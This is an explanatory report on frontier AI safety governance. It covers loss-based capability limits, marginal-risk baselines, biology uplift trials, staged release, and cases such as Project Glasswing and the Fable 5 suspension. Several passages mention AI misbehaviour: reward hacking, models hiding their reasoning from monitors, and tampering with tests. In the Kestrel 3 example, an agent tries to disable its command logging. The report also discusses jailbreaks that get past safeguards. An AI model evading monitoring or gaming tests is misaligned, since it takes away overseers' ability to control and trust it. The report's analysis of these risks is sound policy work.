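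Kaplan also warned that developers could game the measure to get around a limit. A developer could make a model look less capable than it is by leaving text that resembles the test set out of pretraining, which would worsen the model's loss, and then teaching it the same material in a later stage. If a limit applied only to pretraining, developers would shift more effort to reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach a model to chase scores or pursue the wrong goals. Larger pretrained models may even behave better. On Anthropic's automated measure of misalignment, where lower is better, Haiku 5.5 scored 3.19 and the larger Fable 5.2 scored 2.67. But Kaplan cautioned that models' growing awareness of tests makes those scores harder to interpret.

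Comparing companies is also difficult, as Pachocki acknowledged. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 800. If one divides it into 1,000 tokens and the other into 800, their average losses per token are 0.8 and 1.0. Dividing by the number of characters would remove that difference, but the scores would still depend on the choice of text. OpenAI's published figures measure how well its models predict the company's own internal code, which rivals can't use. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Microsoft's AI chief also objected that different companies' scores are not directly comparable.

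No one knows the lowest possible loss either, since some text is unpredictable even in principle. If it were 0.60, a fall from 0.80 to 0.70 would remove half of the avoidable loss, and a further fall of 0.05 would remove half of what was left. Limits set at even intervals of loss would then allow larger and larger jumps in ability.

Kaplan prefers a combination of measures. Developers would run capability benchmarks on finished models, test directly whether a model can evade monitoring, and track how much AI speeds up research. They would also bring in resident outside auditors, and wait a while before using a new model internally to build its successor. This combination would detect gains from reinforcement learning that loss doesn't capture. But the benchmarks will saturate as earlier ones did, and they can reveal only abilities somebody thought to test.

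Training compute, which some laws use to set thresholds, looks like a weaker measure than either proposal. Kaplan disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than the 10^26 operations that California's SB 53 uses to define a frontier model. As developers learn to train better models with the same amount of compute, the models that fall below a fixed threshold become more capable every year. Loss would at least reflect the part of that improvement that comes from pretraining.

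Kaplan has the stronger argument about a binding limit. The o3 case shows that loss alone can't determine which models are safe to build, and Pachocki, who proposed limits based on "perplexity and other measurements", doesn't claim that it can. Loss would work better as a trigger for tests. A developer whose new model predicts text much better than the last should assume that it has abilities nobody has listed, keep it isolated, and spend more on elicitation before anyone uses it. The developer should run the usual tests even if the loss hasn't changed, because o1 and o3 showed how much a model's abilities can improve without a change in loss.

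Both men's proposals also depend on knowing whether people can still monitor a model. Currently, other programs read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, and Pachocki's example of a milestone is a successor to this method. Kaplan concedes that stronger models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, and that Claude Mythos 5.1 was better than earlier models at controlling what its reasoning shows when asked to. He still expects monitoring models to catch specific misconduct, such as tampering with a test, if developers make them stronger as the models they watch improve. Pachocki has not yet proposed a figure or date for the first limit, and developers would have to agree on a test of the new monitoring method before they could know when they were allowed to exceed that limit.

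## Comparing a frontier model's risk with a baseline

A capability test can establish that a model gives good advice on breaking into a network, but not whether an intruder could have found equally good advice elsewhere. If the same help is a web search away, releasing the model may change very little. Developers therefore also estimate marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what people could already do without it:

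marginal risk = expected harm with the model − expected harm without it

Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) explain in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* that the difference between the risk with a model and the risk without it is usually easier to estimate than the total risk. Catastrophes are too rare to give a reliable rate, but testers can give a model to one group of people, withhold it from another, and compare how the two groups do on a safe task similar to the dangerous one. The difficulty is deciding what counts as being without the model.

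### Four baselines for one model

Suppose 1,000 amateur intruders try to break into small companies each year, and each successful break-in costs the victim $100,000. With a new model's help, 18% of them would succeed, causing $18 million of damage. The model's marginal risk depends on what they would have used instead (all the figures are invented):

| What intruders would otherwise use | Success rate | Yearly damage | Marginal risk of the new model |
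|---|---|---|---|
| Internet search only | 5% | $5 million | $13 million |
| The developer's previous release | 14% | $14 million | $4 million |
| The best model already public | 17% | $17 million | $1 million |
| The best open-weight model | 11% | $11 million | $7 million |

The developer and a critic could both be correct if they used different baselines, even if the developer announced that its model adds 6% to the damage intruders can already do and the critic replied that it more than triples that damage.

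Internet search is the right baseline for judging how much AI as a whole has changed the risk. The best public model is better for predicting what will change the day after the release, provided intruders would really have used it. Comparing the new model with the previous release shows the developer how its own product has changed, but is a poor measure of the change in overall risk if a rival already offers something stronger. The best open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, matters because nobody can recall it. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, but the 11% will remain available whatever the companies do.

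Safeguards complicate the comparison. The best public model might reach 17% only when tested with its safeguards off. If those safeguards limit intruders to 8% in practice, a new model without comparable safeguards adds $10 million of damage rather than $1 million. Testers should therefore compare what a determined intruder could get from each product as its developer offers it.

A model may also attract people who would not otherwise have attempted an intrusion. If it attracts 500 more intruders, the damage with the new model rises to $27 million, although no individual's chance of success has changed. Tests that measure only the success rate will not detect this increase.

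Even a good comparison made when an open-weight model is released can go out of date. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) warns that later training by users can weaken a model's protections. It also finds that most current evaluations don't systematically compare models with existing tools and proprietary models.

A percentage increase in risk can mislead on its own. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating the increase in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

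Some researchers estimate the whole chain of events that leads to harm. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) estimates each factor in an attack twice, first assuming that AI gives attackers no significant help, then assuming that every attacker in the scenario makes full use of it. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) bases the baseline estimates on historical rates and case studies and has experts check the estimates. This method works better for crimes that people already commit than for loss of control, because there is no pre-AI rate of AI systems escaping their operators.

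### How an uplift trial works

An uplift trial measures how much better people do with a model than without it. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report the largest public trial in a biology laboratory in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They tested whether AI models would help beginners do the kind of work needed to build a virus from its genetic sequence.

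The first step is to recruit people who resemble the users of concern. Experts are a poor substitute for novices because they can spot wrong answers and ask better questions. Hong and colleagues recruited 153 people in the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques.

Next, testers assign people to groups at random, rather than letting those who like AI choose to use it, so that talent and motivation are spread by chance. In this trial, 77 participants could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters for dangerous requests switched off. The other 76 had only the internet, and the researchers blocked their access to AI tools, including the AI summaries above search results. Everyone had taken the same four-hour course on using language models before the assignment, so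 both groups had the same training.

The tasks should resemble the dangerous activity as closely as safety allows. In one study, participants worked in a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The researchers gave them goals but no instructions, and had them choose materials from an inventory that included useless ones. The core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a virus that doesn't cause disease.

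The people who score the work shouldn't know which participants had the model. In the study, two couriers collected the samples under random codes and shuffled the two groups' samples together before other staff measured them. The researchers publicly registered the main outcome before the work began and registered their analysis plan before learning which participants were in which group. They lowered the pass mark for virus production after the study ended, but they still didn't know the group assignments when they did so.

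### What a null result can exclude

Four of the 77 people with models finished the core sequence (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

The trial found no significant difference, but the interval is more informative. If 66 of 1,000 novices with only the internet finished the sequence, anywhere from 16 to about 170 of 1,000 novices with models might finish it. The trial is therefore good evidence that mid-2025 models didn't triple a novice's chance of success, but it can't rule out that they doubled it.

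Hong and colleagues had planned for much higher completion rates, 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. At the 6.6% rate they saw in the internet group, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a rise to 12% and a 73% chance of detecting a rise to 17%.

A developer who wants to cite such a trial as evidence of safety should treat it as a non-inferiority test that measures harm instead of accuracy. If the developer could tolerate at most a doubling, this trial fails the test because its interval reaches 2.62. If models made no difference and 6.6% of each group finished, testers would need about 930 novices for an 80% chance of excluding a doubling. That is six times as many as in this trial, and each would spend two months in a laboratory.

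Other results from the trial point towards a modest benefit. In the cell-culture task, 68.8% of participants with models succeeded, against 55.3% of those without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Those with models also succeeded about six days earlier. The researchers split the later tasks into 22 steps, and 21 of them were completed by more people in the model group than in the other group.

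The researchers also used a statistical model to combine the evidence from all the tasks. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and about an 86% probability that the true ratio was above 1. (The upper end matches the main result's by coincidence.) They chose this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less trust than the registered one, which rests on only nine successes, but it uses far more of the data. Both analyses suggest that AI probably helped somewhat, but probably less than tripled the chance of success.

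The trial did not cover obtaining materials or setting up a laboratory, and a model might or might not help with those steps. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, was one of the trial's two named funders. The funders advised on parts of the design but had no authority over it.

### How much the trial says about later models

The last session took place on 22 August 2025. By the time the paper appeared six months later, newer models had replaced most of those the participants had used, and developers have since released several more generations. The upper limit of 2.62 applies to the old models and the ways novices used them, so it shouldn't be quoted as a limit for Claude Fable 5.2.

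Models often produced incorrect DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials for assembling them. Better models may make fewer such errors, but other obstacles could last longer. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, presumably because it is easier to learn a hand movement by watching it. About 40% of the model group never uploaded a photograph of their work, so part of the result reflects how people used the models.

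In a trial published the same month, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices biology problems to solve on a computer, some of which took up to 13 hours. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, with an interval from 2.63 to 6.87. The two trials' very different results are compatible because this one scored answers, while the other scored living cells and finished DNA. They suggest that a large gain on computer problems can shrink in laboratory work. Models working alone often did better on the computer problems than novices using them, so the 4.16 figure may underestimate what a more skilful user would gain.

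The internet group's results will stay useful longer than the rest of the laboratory trial, because they describe people without AI and a new model doesn't change them. A later trial could reuse those 76 results, with less weight than new ones, and assign most of its new participants to the current models. It should still include some people without models, in case the new recruits are more able or the laboratory is easier to use than in the first trial.

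Developers cannot run an eight-week trial for every release, but they could run a large one occasionally to find out which quicker tests predict real uplift. Recording how many steps each participant completes would help, because a pass/fail result would not show that someone had reached step 15 of 22.

### Models similar to one already assessed

The safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) already lets a developer of frontier models skip some duties if a new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference model must have been on the market before the code came out or have gone through a full risk assessment. The developer must also know enough about the reference model and have no other good reason to think its risks are unacceptable.

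For each kind of risk, the new model must meet three conditions. First, the developer foresees no materially different way for it to cause harm. Second, it scores no higher than the reference model on up-to-date, lightweight benchmarks, except for negligible differences or minor gains that don't materially raise the risk. Third, no other known difference, such as weaker safeguards, would materially raise the risk.

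A developer whose model qualifies doesn't have to arrange independent external evaluations for that risk or give outside researchers free access for monitoring it. The developer also doesn't have to publish summaries, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. OpenAI says in its Frontier Governance Framework that it won't consider routine six-monthly updates to a qualifying model's report necessary.

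The code contains a sensible defence against drift. A reference model released after the code must have completed the full assessment, so a model that skipped part of it apparently can't become a reference. Small increases in risk therefore can't build up unnoticed over a series of comparisons. If a model loses its reference status, the developer has six months to find another reference or complete the steps it skipped.

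The benchmarks are a weaker point, because a much stronger model could be exempted from outside testing if it only matches the baseline's score on a saturated test. Developers should use this exemption only with tests on which scores are still below the maximum.

The code also frees a developer from its commitment to protect a model against theft if an open-weight model is more capable. Protecting a model does little good when a thief could download a better one. However, a model that is less capable overall may still be better at one dangerous task, in which case protecting it would still matter.

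### When a rival releases first

Company frameworks go further than the code and let a rival's conduct affect a developer's own safeguards or risk assessment. Williams and colleagues found such language in at least six of the 13 frameworks published by October 2025. The wording differs a good deal:

| Framework | How other companies' models can matter |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | OpenAI may adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a model rated High or Critical without comparable ones |
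| Anthropic, May 2025 | Anthropic might lower its safeguards if a rival passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent ones |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | The company may adjust security for a model that is not meaningfully more capable than public models with weaker security |
| Microsoft, February 2025 | Microsoft considers what a model adds to existing tools, including open-weight models |
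| Meta, February 2025 | A model is "critical" only if the harmful scenario would not happen without that particular model |
| Amazon, February 2025 | Amazon asks whether a model adds materially to public research or existing tools |

Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since replaced these texts, and OpenAI was rewriting its own in August 2026.

OpenAI's clause has the clearest conditions. The 2025 text requires OpenAI to rigorously confirm what the rival has done, judge that a change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and announce the change publicly. OpenAI must also remain more protective than the rival and share information to support that claim.

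The reasoning is that expensive safeguards do little good if malicious users can switch to a weaker product. This is true of some kinds of misuse, but to apply the argument honestly, a company must establish that the rival's model has the dangerous ability, that the rival's safeguards are weaker, and that loosening its own would leave total risk about the same. Developers struggle to determine whether even their own models have a dangerous ability, and rivals often keep their safeguards confidential. The company can also benefit from getting this wrong, because overrating the rival's model or underrating its safeguards would justify spending less on its own.

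Some harms grow with the number of users, no matter how many similar products exist. Williams and colleagues give the example of damage to users' mental health. If a rival's poorly safeguarded chatbot has a million users and seriously harms one in 100,000 of them, it harms ten people. A company with a billion users that lowered its safeguards to the same level would seriously harm 10,000.

The review *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) objects that such comparisons make a company's risk assessment depend on other companies' tolerance for risk. The objection was about Microsoft, but it applies even more to Meta's wording. If two companies' models could each enable the same attack, the attack would still be possible if either model were unavailable, so neither would count as critical.

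### When every release has an excuse

The amateur intruders in the earlier example succeed 5% of the time with internet search alone. If companies take turns releasing slightly better models, each model might raise the success rate by one percentage point above the best model already public. Each release would then add $1 million of damage a year, and each company's rule allows it to add up to $2 million. After 20 releases, intruders would succeed 25% of the time and do $25 million of damage a year, five times as much as before, even though no company had broken its rule.

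When each frontier model is compared only with models already released, small increases in risk can add up, just as small losses in accuracy can when a buyer compares each release only with the last. With frontier models, though, the harm falls on people who never chose the product, and the releases come from several companies, none of which has to assess the total risk. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* describes this danger and finds that developers' policies are inconsistent about whether their baseline includes existing AI models.

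The LessWrong post *marginal risk is bs* makes the complaint more bluntly, arguing that the concept has become a way for institutions to justify unacceptable risks. An example in the discussion there involves three developers, each with an independent 80% chance of going badly wrong. If going badly wrong means causing a catastrophe, the total risk is 99.2% (1 − 0.2³), and it would still be 96% with only two developers. Each developer can therefore say that it adds only 3.2 percentage points. These contributions add up to 9.6 points, although the risk would fall to zero if all three stopped.

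Other industries also compare new products with existing ones. A principle in European transport regulation requires a new system to be at least as safe overall as the current state of the art, so a safer train raises the standard for the next one. But if AI companies compare their new models with the most dangerous model available, each more dangerous model lowers the standard for later ones.

Comparing every release with the same early baseline would stop the drift. OpenAI already uses a fixed baseline for biology, where its High threshold is based on how much a model helps novices compared with the tools available in 2021. If companies limited damage to $10 million above the level possible with the internet alone, the tenth release would only just pass, and the eleventh would fail.

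That seems unfair to the eleventh company, which added no more risk than any of the others. Holding back its model may also prevent little harm if the tenth company's model is still on sale. And the baseline gets harder to reproduce as people forget how to work without AI. Hong and colleagues had to block AI on every device, and four people in the internet group still reported occasionally using AI tools to help with the study. The best use of a fixed baseline is to decide whether a model needs strong safeguards. A comparison with current products can then help decide which extra measures would make a difference.

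An absolute cap on risk is simpler in principle. Under the European Commission's code, a developer may go ahead only if a model's risks are acceptable, with a safety margin, whatever its rivals have released. But each developer writes its own criteria for "acceptable". It can't easily take them from existing standards, because most risk-management standards for AI predate frontier models, as *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) observes. A cap on each model also doesn't limit the total risk when ten companies each stay just below it.

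Shared baselines would address that problem most directly and save money. If five companies each ran a separate trial with 75 people using a model and 75 without, they would need 750 participants. In a joint trial, five groups of 75 could share one comparison group of 170, for a total of 545. Every estimate would be more precise, and no company could choose a flattering baseline. According to Williams and colleagues, the Frontier Model Forum has warned of "risk creep" and suggested that companies harmonise their practices, but it is still unclear what those practices should be.

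Companies would still need a plan for when the shared total exceeds the limit. A comparison can show that this has happened, but not which company should withdraw a model.

### Benefits need a baseline too

When a model can find software flaws, the marginal-risk calculation should include part of its benefit to defenders, because preventing attacks reduces the expected harm.

In a hypothetical example, attackers find 30 usable flaws a year and defenders fix 10 of them in time, leaving 20 open. After a new model is released, attackers find 100 a year and defenders fix 80 in time, which still leaves 20 open. An uplift trial with attackers would show that the model more than triples their output, and one with defenders would show an even larger gain. Neither trial would measure how quickly defenders install repairs, which affects how many flaws stay open. Even if that number doesn't change,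 risk may shift from large companies with security teams to small hospitals without them.

Developers should also measure a model's benefits and harms against the same baseline. If they compare its harms with those of the best rival model but its benefits with a world without AI, the harms will look too small relative to the benefits. If the rival's model could already help intruders, it could already help engineers too, so it should count in both comparisons.

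Even an honest comparison may not produce a single figure. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) proposes a framework for assessing the marginal risk of open models, but acknowledges that it offers no way to weigh marginal benefits against that risk. It also leaves out the downsides of not releasing a model.

Suppose a release would bring $1 billion of benefits but carries a one-in-10,000 chance of a disaster that kills a million people. The expected loss is 100 lives. If a government values a life at $10 million, that loss equals the benefit. At a chance of one in 1,000, the expected harm would be ten times the benefit, and at one in 100,000 it would be a tenth of the benefit. No trial can distinguish between these probabilities. Even in the laboratory trial, where researchers could count every success, the upper end of the main interval was 11 times the lower end.

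The valuation also assumes that one group's gain can offset another's loss. The people killed in an attack are mostly not the patients who benefit from a new drug, and they receive none of the profits.

Under its 2025 framework, Meta considers benefits when deciding how to release models below its critical threshold. That is reasonable by itself, but Williams and colleagues point out that if Meta accepts weaker safeguards because of a model's benefits, rivals that compare themselves with Meta could weaken theirs too, even if their own models offer fewer benefits.

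Developers can avoid some of these trade-offs by giving defenders access before attackers, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview in Project Glasswing. This changes the balance between benefit and harm without requiring anyone to assign a value to either.

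## Deciding who gets a new model, stage by stage

Giving defenders a model before attackers is one form of staged release. Staged release works only if somebody has decided beforehand what would justify widening access at each stage and what would stop it. Otherwise, the model reaches everyone on schedule, whatever the early users find.

### Five stages

A cautious developer would start with its own staff and then let in vetted partners. A limited group of ordinary customers would follow, and after them everyone else. Some developers also plan to release the weights, the parameters that let anyone run the model on their own computers. Each stage needs its own evidence:

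| Stage | Evidence to gather first | Threshold that must hold | Comparison that counts | What to monitor | What halts or reverses it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Tests of dangerous abilities with safeguards off; a trial of the isolation and monitoring | Controls on staff use match the highest danger level the model may have reached | The previous release: does the new one break rules or evade monitoring more often? | Everything the model does with its tools and permissions | An attempt to evade monitoring, or a test result above the assumed level |
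| Vetted partners | Explanations for every incident in internal use; background checks; a contract on who may use the model | Security is strong enough to prevent theft and sharing | The partners' existing tools: do they find and fix more flaws with the new model? | Each partner's use; flaws found and flaws fixed | Shared or stolen access; flaws piling up faster than repairs |
| Limited general access | Outsiders' attempts to bypass the safeguards; the partners' results | With safeguards on, users get no help above the capability threshold | The best public product as sold: could an intruder get more from the new model? | Bypasses, wrongly blocked requests, suspicious accounts | A bypass that gives intruders help they can't get elsewhere |
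| General access | Rates of bypasses and wrong blocks in the limited stage; a rehearsed way back | The same capability threshold, plus the requirement for ordinary usefulness | The best public product, and a fixed early baseline so that small increases don't add up | The same signs, plus harm reported outside the company | A bypass that works for many kinds of attack, or more incidents than the preset limit |
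| Release of weights | Tests after skilled people have removed the safeguards and trained the model further | The model stays below the capability threshold with no safeguards at all | The best open-weight model, and the fixed early baseline | Modified copies and reported harm | Nothing can; the developer can only hold back its next model |

A model with no dangerous abilities can skip most of this and go straight to general access.

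The threshold and the comparison will sometimes lead to different decisions. The threshold is better for deciding whether to open a stage, because a dangerous ability doesn't become safe when a rival sells it too. The comparison is more useful when somebody finds a fault and the developer has to decide whether to withdraw the model, because withdrawing it prevents very little if every other product on the market gives the same answer.

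### One model's progress

Suppose a developer has trained a general-purpose model called Kestrel 3. With its safeguards off, it breaks into a simulated company network in 7 of 10 attempts, compared with 1 of 10 for Kestrel 2. Kestrel 3 has crossed the developer's capability threshold for hacking, which is success in half of the attempts, so it needs strong safeguards before the public can use it.

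Four hundred employees try the new model on isolated computers. In the second week, an agent working to speed up a program tries to switch off the software that logs its commands. The developer halts internal use for four days, finds that a careless permission had given the agent access to the logging software, and removes the permission. It also adds the case to its tests, since the next release may do the same.

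Thirty organisations that maintain widely used software then get the model without its safeguards against hacking. Working on the same code with the same budget, they find 90 serious flaws with Kestrel 3 and 40 with Kestrel 2, so the new model is clearly more useful to them. After a month, they have repaired only 35 of the 90. A thief who copied their list would have 55 flaws to exploit, so the developer adds no more organisations until the list gets shorter.

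In the next stage, 20,000 paying customers will get Kestrel 3 with safeguards on. Before that, outside testers try to get help with 500 attack tasks from this version and from the best rival product. They succeed on 60 tasks with Kestrel 3 and 65 with the rival. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 5.1 percentage points fewer successes with Kestrel 3 to 3.1 points more. The upper end is within the five-point margin the developer had chosen.

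After the stage opens, the filters wrongly block 8% of ordinary sessions, above the 5% limit. The model stays at this stage for three more weeks, until a new filter lowers the figure to 4%. The testers then repeat the attack tasks, because a filter that blocks fewer harmless requests may also catch fewer harmful ones.

A week after general release, a user publishes a trick that makes Kestrel 3 explain an old software flaw. Kestrel 2 and the rival product explain the same flaw without any trick, so the developer repairs the filter and leaves Kestrel 3 on sale. A month later, someone finds a trick that unlocks complete attacks on many kinds of system. Within an hour, the developer sends every request about computer security to Kestrel 2 and all others still to Kestrel 3.

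The developer had hoped to release the weights as well. Its own rule prevents this, because anyone who downloaded Kestrel 3 could remove the safeguards, and without them the model is above the threshold. The developer instead releases the weights of a smaller model, after testers have tried hard to train hacking skills into it and failed.

### The parallel with limited production

Weapon buyers have long used a similar stage, a limited production run before full production. Title 10 of the U.S. Code defines that run as the smallest quantity needed to supply the operational test, establish a production line and increase output in an orderly way. A limited run and a limited release both limit the consequences of a mistake while people are still learning about the system.

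A developer can switch off a model in minutes if it runs on the developer's own computers. A weapon programme is harder to reverse. When officials approved full production of the P-8A, the Navy already had 13 flawed aircraft, and by that stage a programme also has suppliers and workers who depend on it.

The tenth aircraft off the line is much like the hundredth, and similar crews will fly both. When an AI developer widens access, however, the model stays the same and the users change. The partners with early access may all be security engineers under contract, while the public includes students, hospital clerks and criminals. The developer may also change the safeguards between stages, in which case the partners will have tested a configuration that the public never gets.

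AI developers sometimes widen access in steps because they can't serve everyone at once, which is also part of why factories increase output gradually. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it planned a gradual rollout to subscribers because it expected very high demand. A stage meant to manage demand provides no evidence about safety, and a developer shouldn't present it as a test.

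### What 10,000 quiet sessions prove

Suppose a model's early users complete 10,000 sessions without a serious incident. As with a run of failed attacks, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000 (three divided by the number of sessions). At that rate, a billion sessions would produce 300,000 serious incidents.

| Sessions without a serious incident | Highest rate this leaves open | Incidents at that rate in a billion sessions |
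|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 300,000 |
| 1 million | 3 in a million | 3,000 |
| 100 million | 3 in 100 million | 30 |

No early stage can rule out rare harm, but a developer can limit the damage by expanding access in steps. If each stage has ten times as many sessions as the last, an incident rate at the upper limit would cause about 30 incidents in the new stage, and the developer would see them and stop. Going from 10,000 sessions to a billion takes five such steps, while doing it in one step risks 300,000 incidents.

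This depends on incidents being discovered quickly. Suppose misuse is spread evenly over a 13-day stage and cases take an average of 60 days to discover. If the delays are exponentially distributed, only about 10% of cases will have been discovered by the end of the stage. Even if no misuse has been found in 10,000 sessions by then, the true rate could still be about 30 in 10,000. Misuse in biology may involve months of laboratory work, so almost none of it could be discovered in that time.

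The calculation also assumes that early sessions resemble later ones, and with vetted partners they don't. If one public session in 10,000 is an attempt at serious misuse, a billion public sessions will include 100,000 attempts, while a million sessions by partners may include none. The partners' clean record would then be evidence of good vetting, but almost no evidence about the safeguards. To test the safeguards, developers have to pay people to attack them. Partners are also more likely than the public to notice a wrong answer before acting on it, so they will have fewer accidents with the same model.

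Small stages are much better at measuring common events than rare ones. If safeguards wrongly block 5% of sessions, 10,000 sessions are enough to measure that rate to within about 0.4 percentage points. A developer can also learn how much work monitoring takes. If one session in 1,000 needs human review, 10,000 sessions a day produce 10 cases, and 10 million produce 10,000. By timing the first 10 reviews, the developer can work out how many reviewers the next stage will need and whether it can hire them.

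### GPT-2, held back and then released

OpenAI tried staged release in 2019 with GPT-2, a model that continued a piece of text in the same style. In February it published a small version and kept back the largest, which had 1.5 billion parameters, because people might use it to write fake news, impersonate others or produce spam. OpenAI made this decision without using a threshold or a comparison, and it had not yet measured how much the model would help anyone do these things.

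OpenAI released larger versions in May and August, and the largest in November. Before the last release, researchers at Cornell University had asked people to rate the credibility of text from several versions. The largest scored 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the August version. OpenAI took the small difference as a reason to release it and reported that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

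The version released in May had scored 6.07, so the increase since then was 0.84, more than four times the increase since August. Comparing each version only with the one before it makes every step look small, in a staged release as in a series of small updates. Holding the model back also achieved less by then, because two computer scientists, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, had built and published a model of the same size in August.

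### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic had much more evidence of danger when it restricted Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One was a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, in a line of code that automated tools had run five million times without detecting it. Anthropic expected other developers' models to have similar skills soon and wanted defenders to fix the flaws first.

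Eleven other organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, joined the project at the start. More than 40 others that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic promised to report publicly within 90 days on what it had learned.

This decision was closer to applying a threshold than to making a comparison. The announcement gave no formal danger level, but it said that AI could now surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting flaws, and it treated that ability as too dangerous for general release. It compared the model with Claude Opus 4.6 to show how much capability had improved, but the restriction didn't depend on what rivals were selling.

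Anthropic also said that before it released such a model widely, it needed safeguards that could detect and block the most dangerous outputs. It planned to try them first on a less capable Opus model. Testing the safeguards in stages is sensible because a failure does less damage with a weaker model. However, attackers also have less reason to try hard against a weaker model, so safeguards that hold up there may still fail on a stronger one.

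### One model with two sets of safeguards

On 9 June, two months later, Anthropic released a model of the same class under two names. Everyone could use Claude Fable 5, which had strong safeguards. Glasswing partners got Claude Mythos 5, the same model without the hacking safeguards. Dianne Na Penn, who leads product management for Anthropic's research, told Fortune (2026) that the company was releasing Fable 5 because it had become more confident in its safeguards.

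This decision therefore also depended on a threshold, but Anthropic applied it to the model and safeguards together. Fable 5 could go to the public because the safeguards would keep users from reaching its dangerous abilities. Smaller AI systems checked each request, and requests about hacking, along with most about biology and chemistry, went to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Anthropic also began keeping all traffic for 30 days so that it could look for attacks spread over many requests.

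Anthropic had offered outsiders rewards for finding a universal jailbreak, a trick that unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour. They found none in over 1,000 hours, although AISI had made some progress towards one in a short trial. By the same arithmetic as for quiet sessions, a thousand hours without success is consistent with a rate of up to three discoveries per 1,000 hours, and the public may spend 100,000 hours trying.

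### Nineteen days without Fable

Three days after the launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop any foreign national from using either model, inside or outside the country. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the order in a letter, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone.

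Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern. The company later learned that the government had seen a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to make Fable 5 identify some software flaws and, in one case, write code that demonstrated how to exploit one. The letter gave outsiders no threshold or comparison for judging the order.

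In its own defense, Anthropic reports in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, identified the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tried could also produce the demonstration, even Claude Haiku 4.5, its small, cheap model from the previous year. On this evidence, the bypass gave an attacker no new capability.

The evidence comes from the company whose product was off the market, and a fault found three days after launch was a fair reason to examine the safeguards more closely. But the comparison is simple enough for anyone with the Amazon report to repeat, and the government could have asked for it before issuing the order. The order also took Mythos 5 away from partners who were using it for defence. If the bypass was the government's only reason, this made little sense, because those partners already had the model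 without those safeguards.

Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The government let some US organisations return to Mythos 5 on 26 June and lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June. Fable 5 came back the next day, 19 days after the order. The new filter also flags more harmless requests during routine programming and, if Anthropic's tests were right, blocks only help that attackers can get from Haiku 4.5.

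Anthropic has since begun working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a way to grade jailbreaks. The proposed score would depend on how far a jailbreak takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little work it takes to use, and how easily other people could find it. Developers and governments could write those scores into their rules for halting a release. The Amazon technique would apparently have scored low on the first two criteria. If the scoring had been agreed in advance, an afternoon of testing might have replaced much of the 19 days.

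### Thirty days before what?

Ten days before the compulsory export order, President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, that set up a voluntary process for similar models. Under this earlier order, the director of the National Security Agency uses a classified test of hacking ability to decide which models are "covered frontier models". Developers may ask whether a model qualifies, give the government access to it, and work with officials to choose trusted partners.

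Accounts differ on when the government gets access to a new model. Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* (2026) and Fortune (2026) described access up to 30 days before a broader release. A summary by the law firm Taft, *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, places this window before the release to trusted partners.

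The law firm is right. The order gives the government up to 30 days with a model before developers "plan to release such models to other trusted partners". This can delay a launch by weeks compared with the press version. Suppose a developer hands over a model on 1 March and the government uses the full 30 days. Under the order's wording, partners get the model on 31 March. If they have it for two weeks, the public gets it on 14 April. Under the press version, partners could get it on 1 March and the public on 31 March.

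The government can take up to 30 days. A draft of the order had allowed 90, and PPC Land reports that Trump put off signing it after objections from industry. The order sets no minimum or maximum length for the partner stage.

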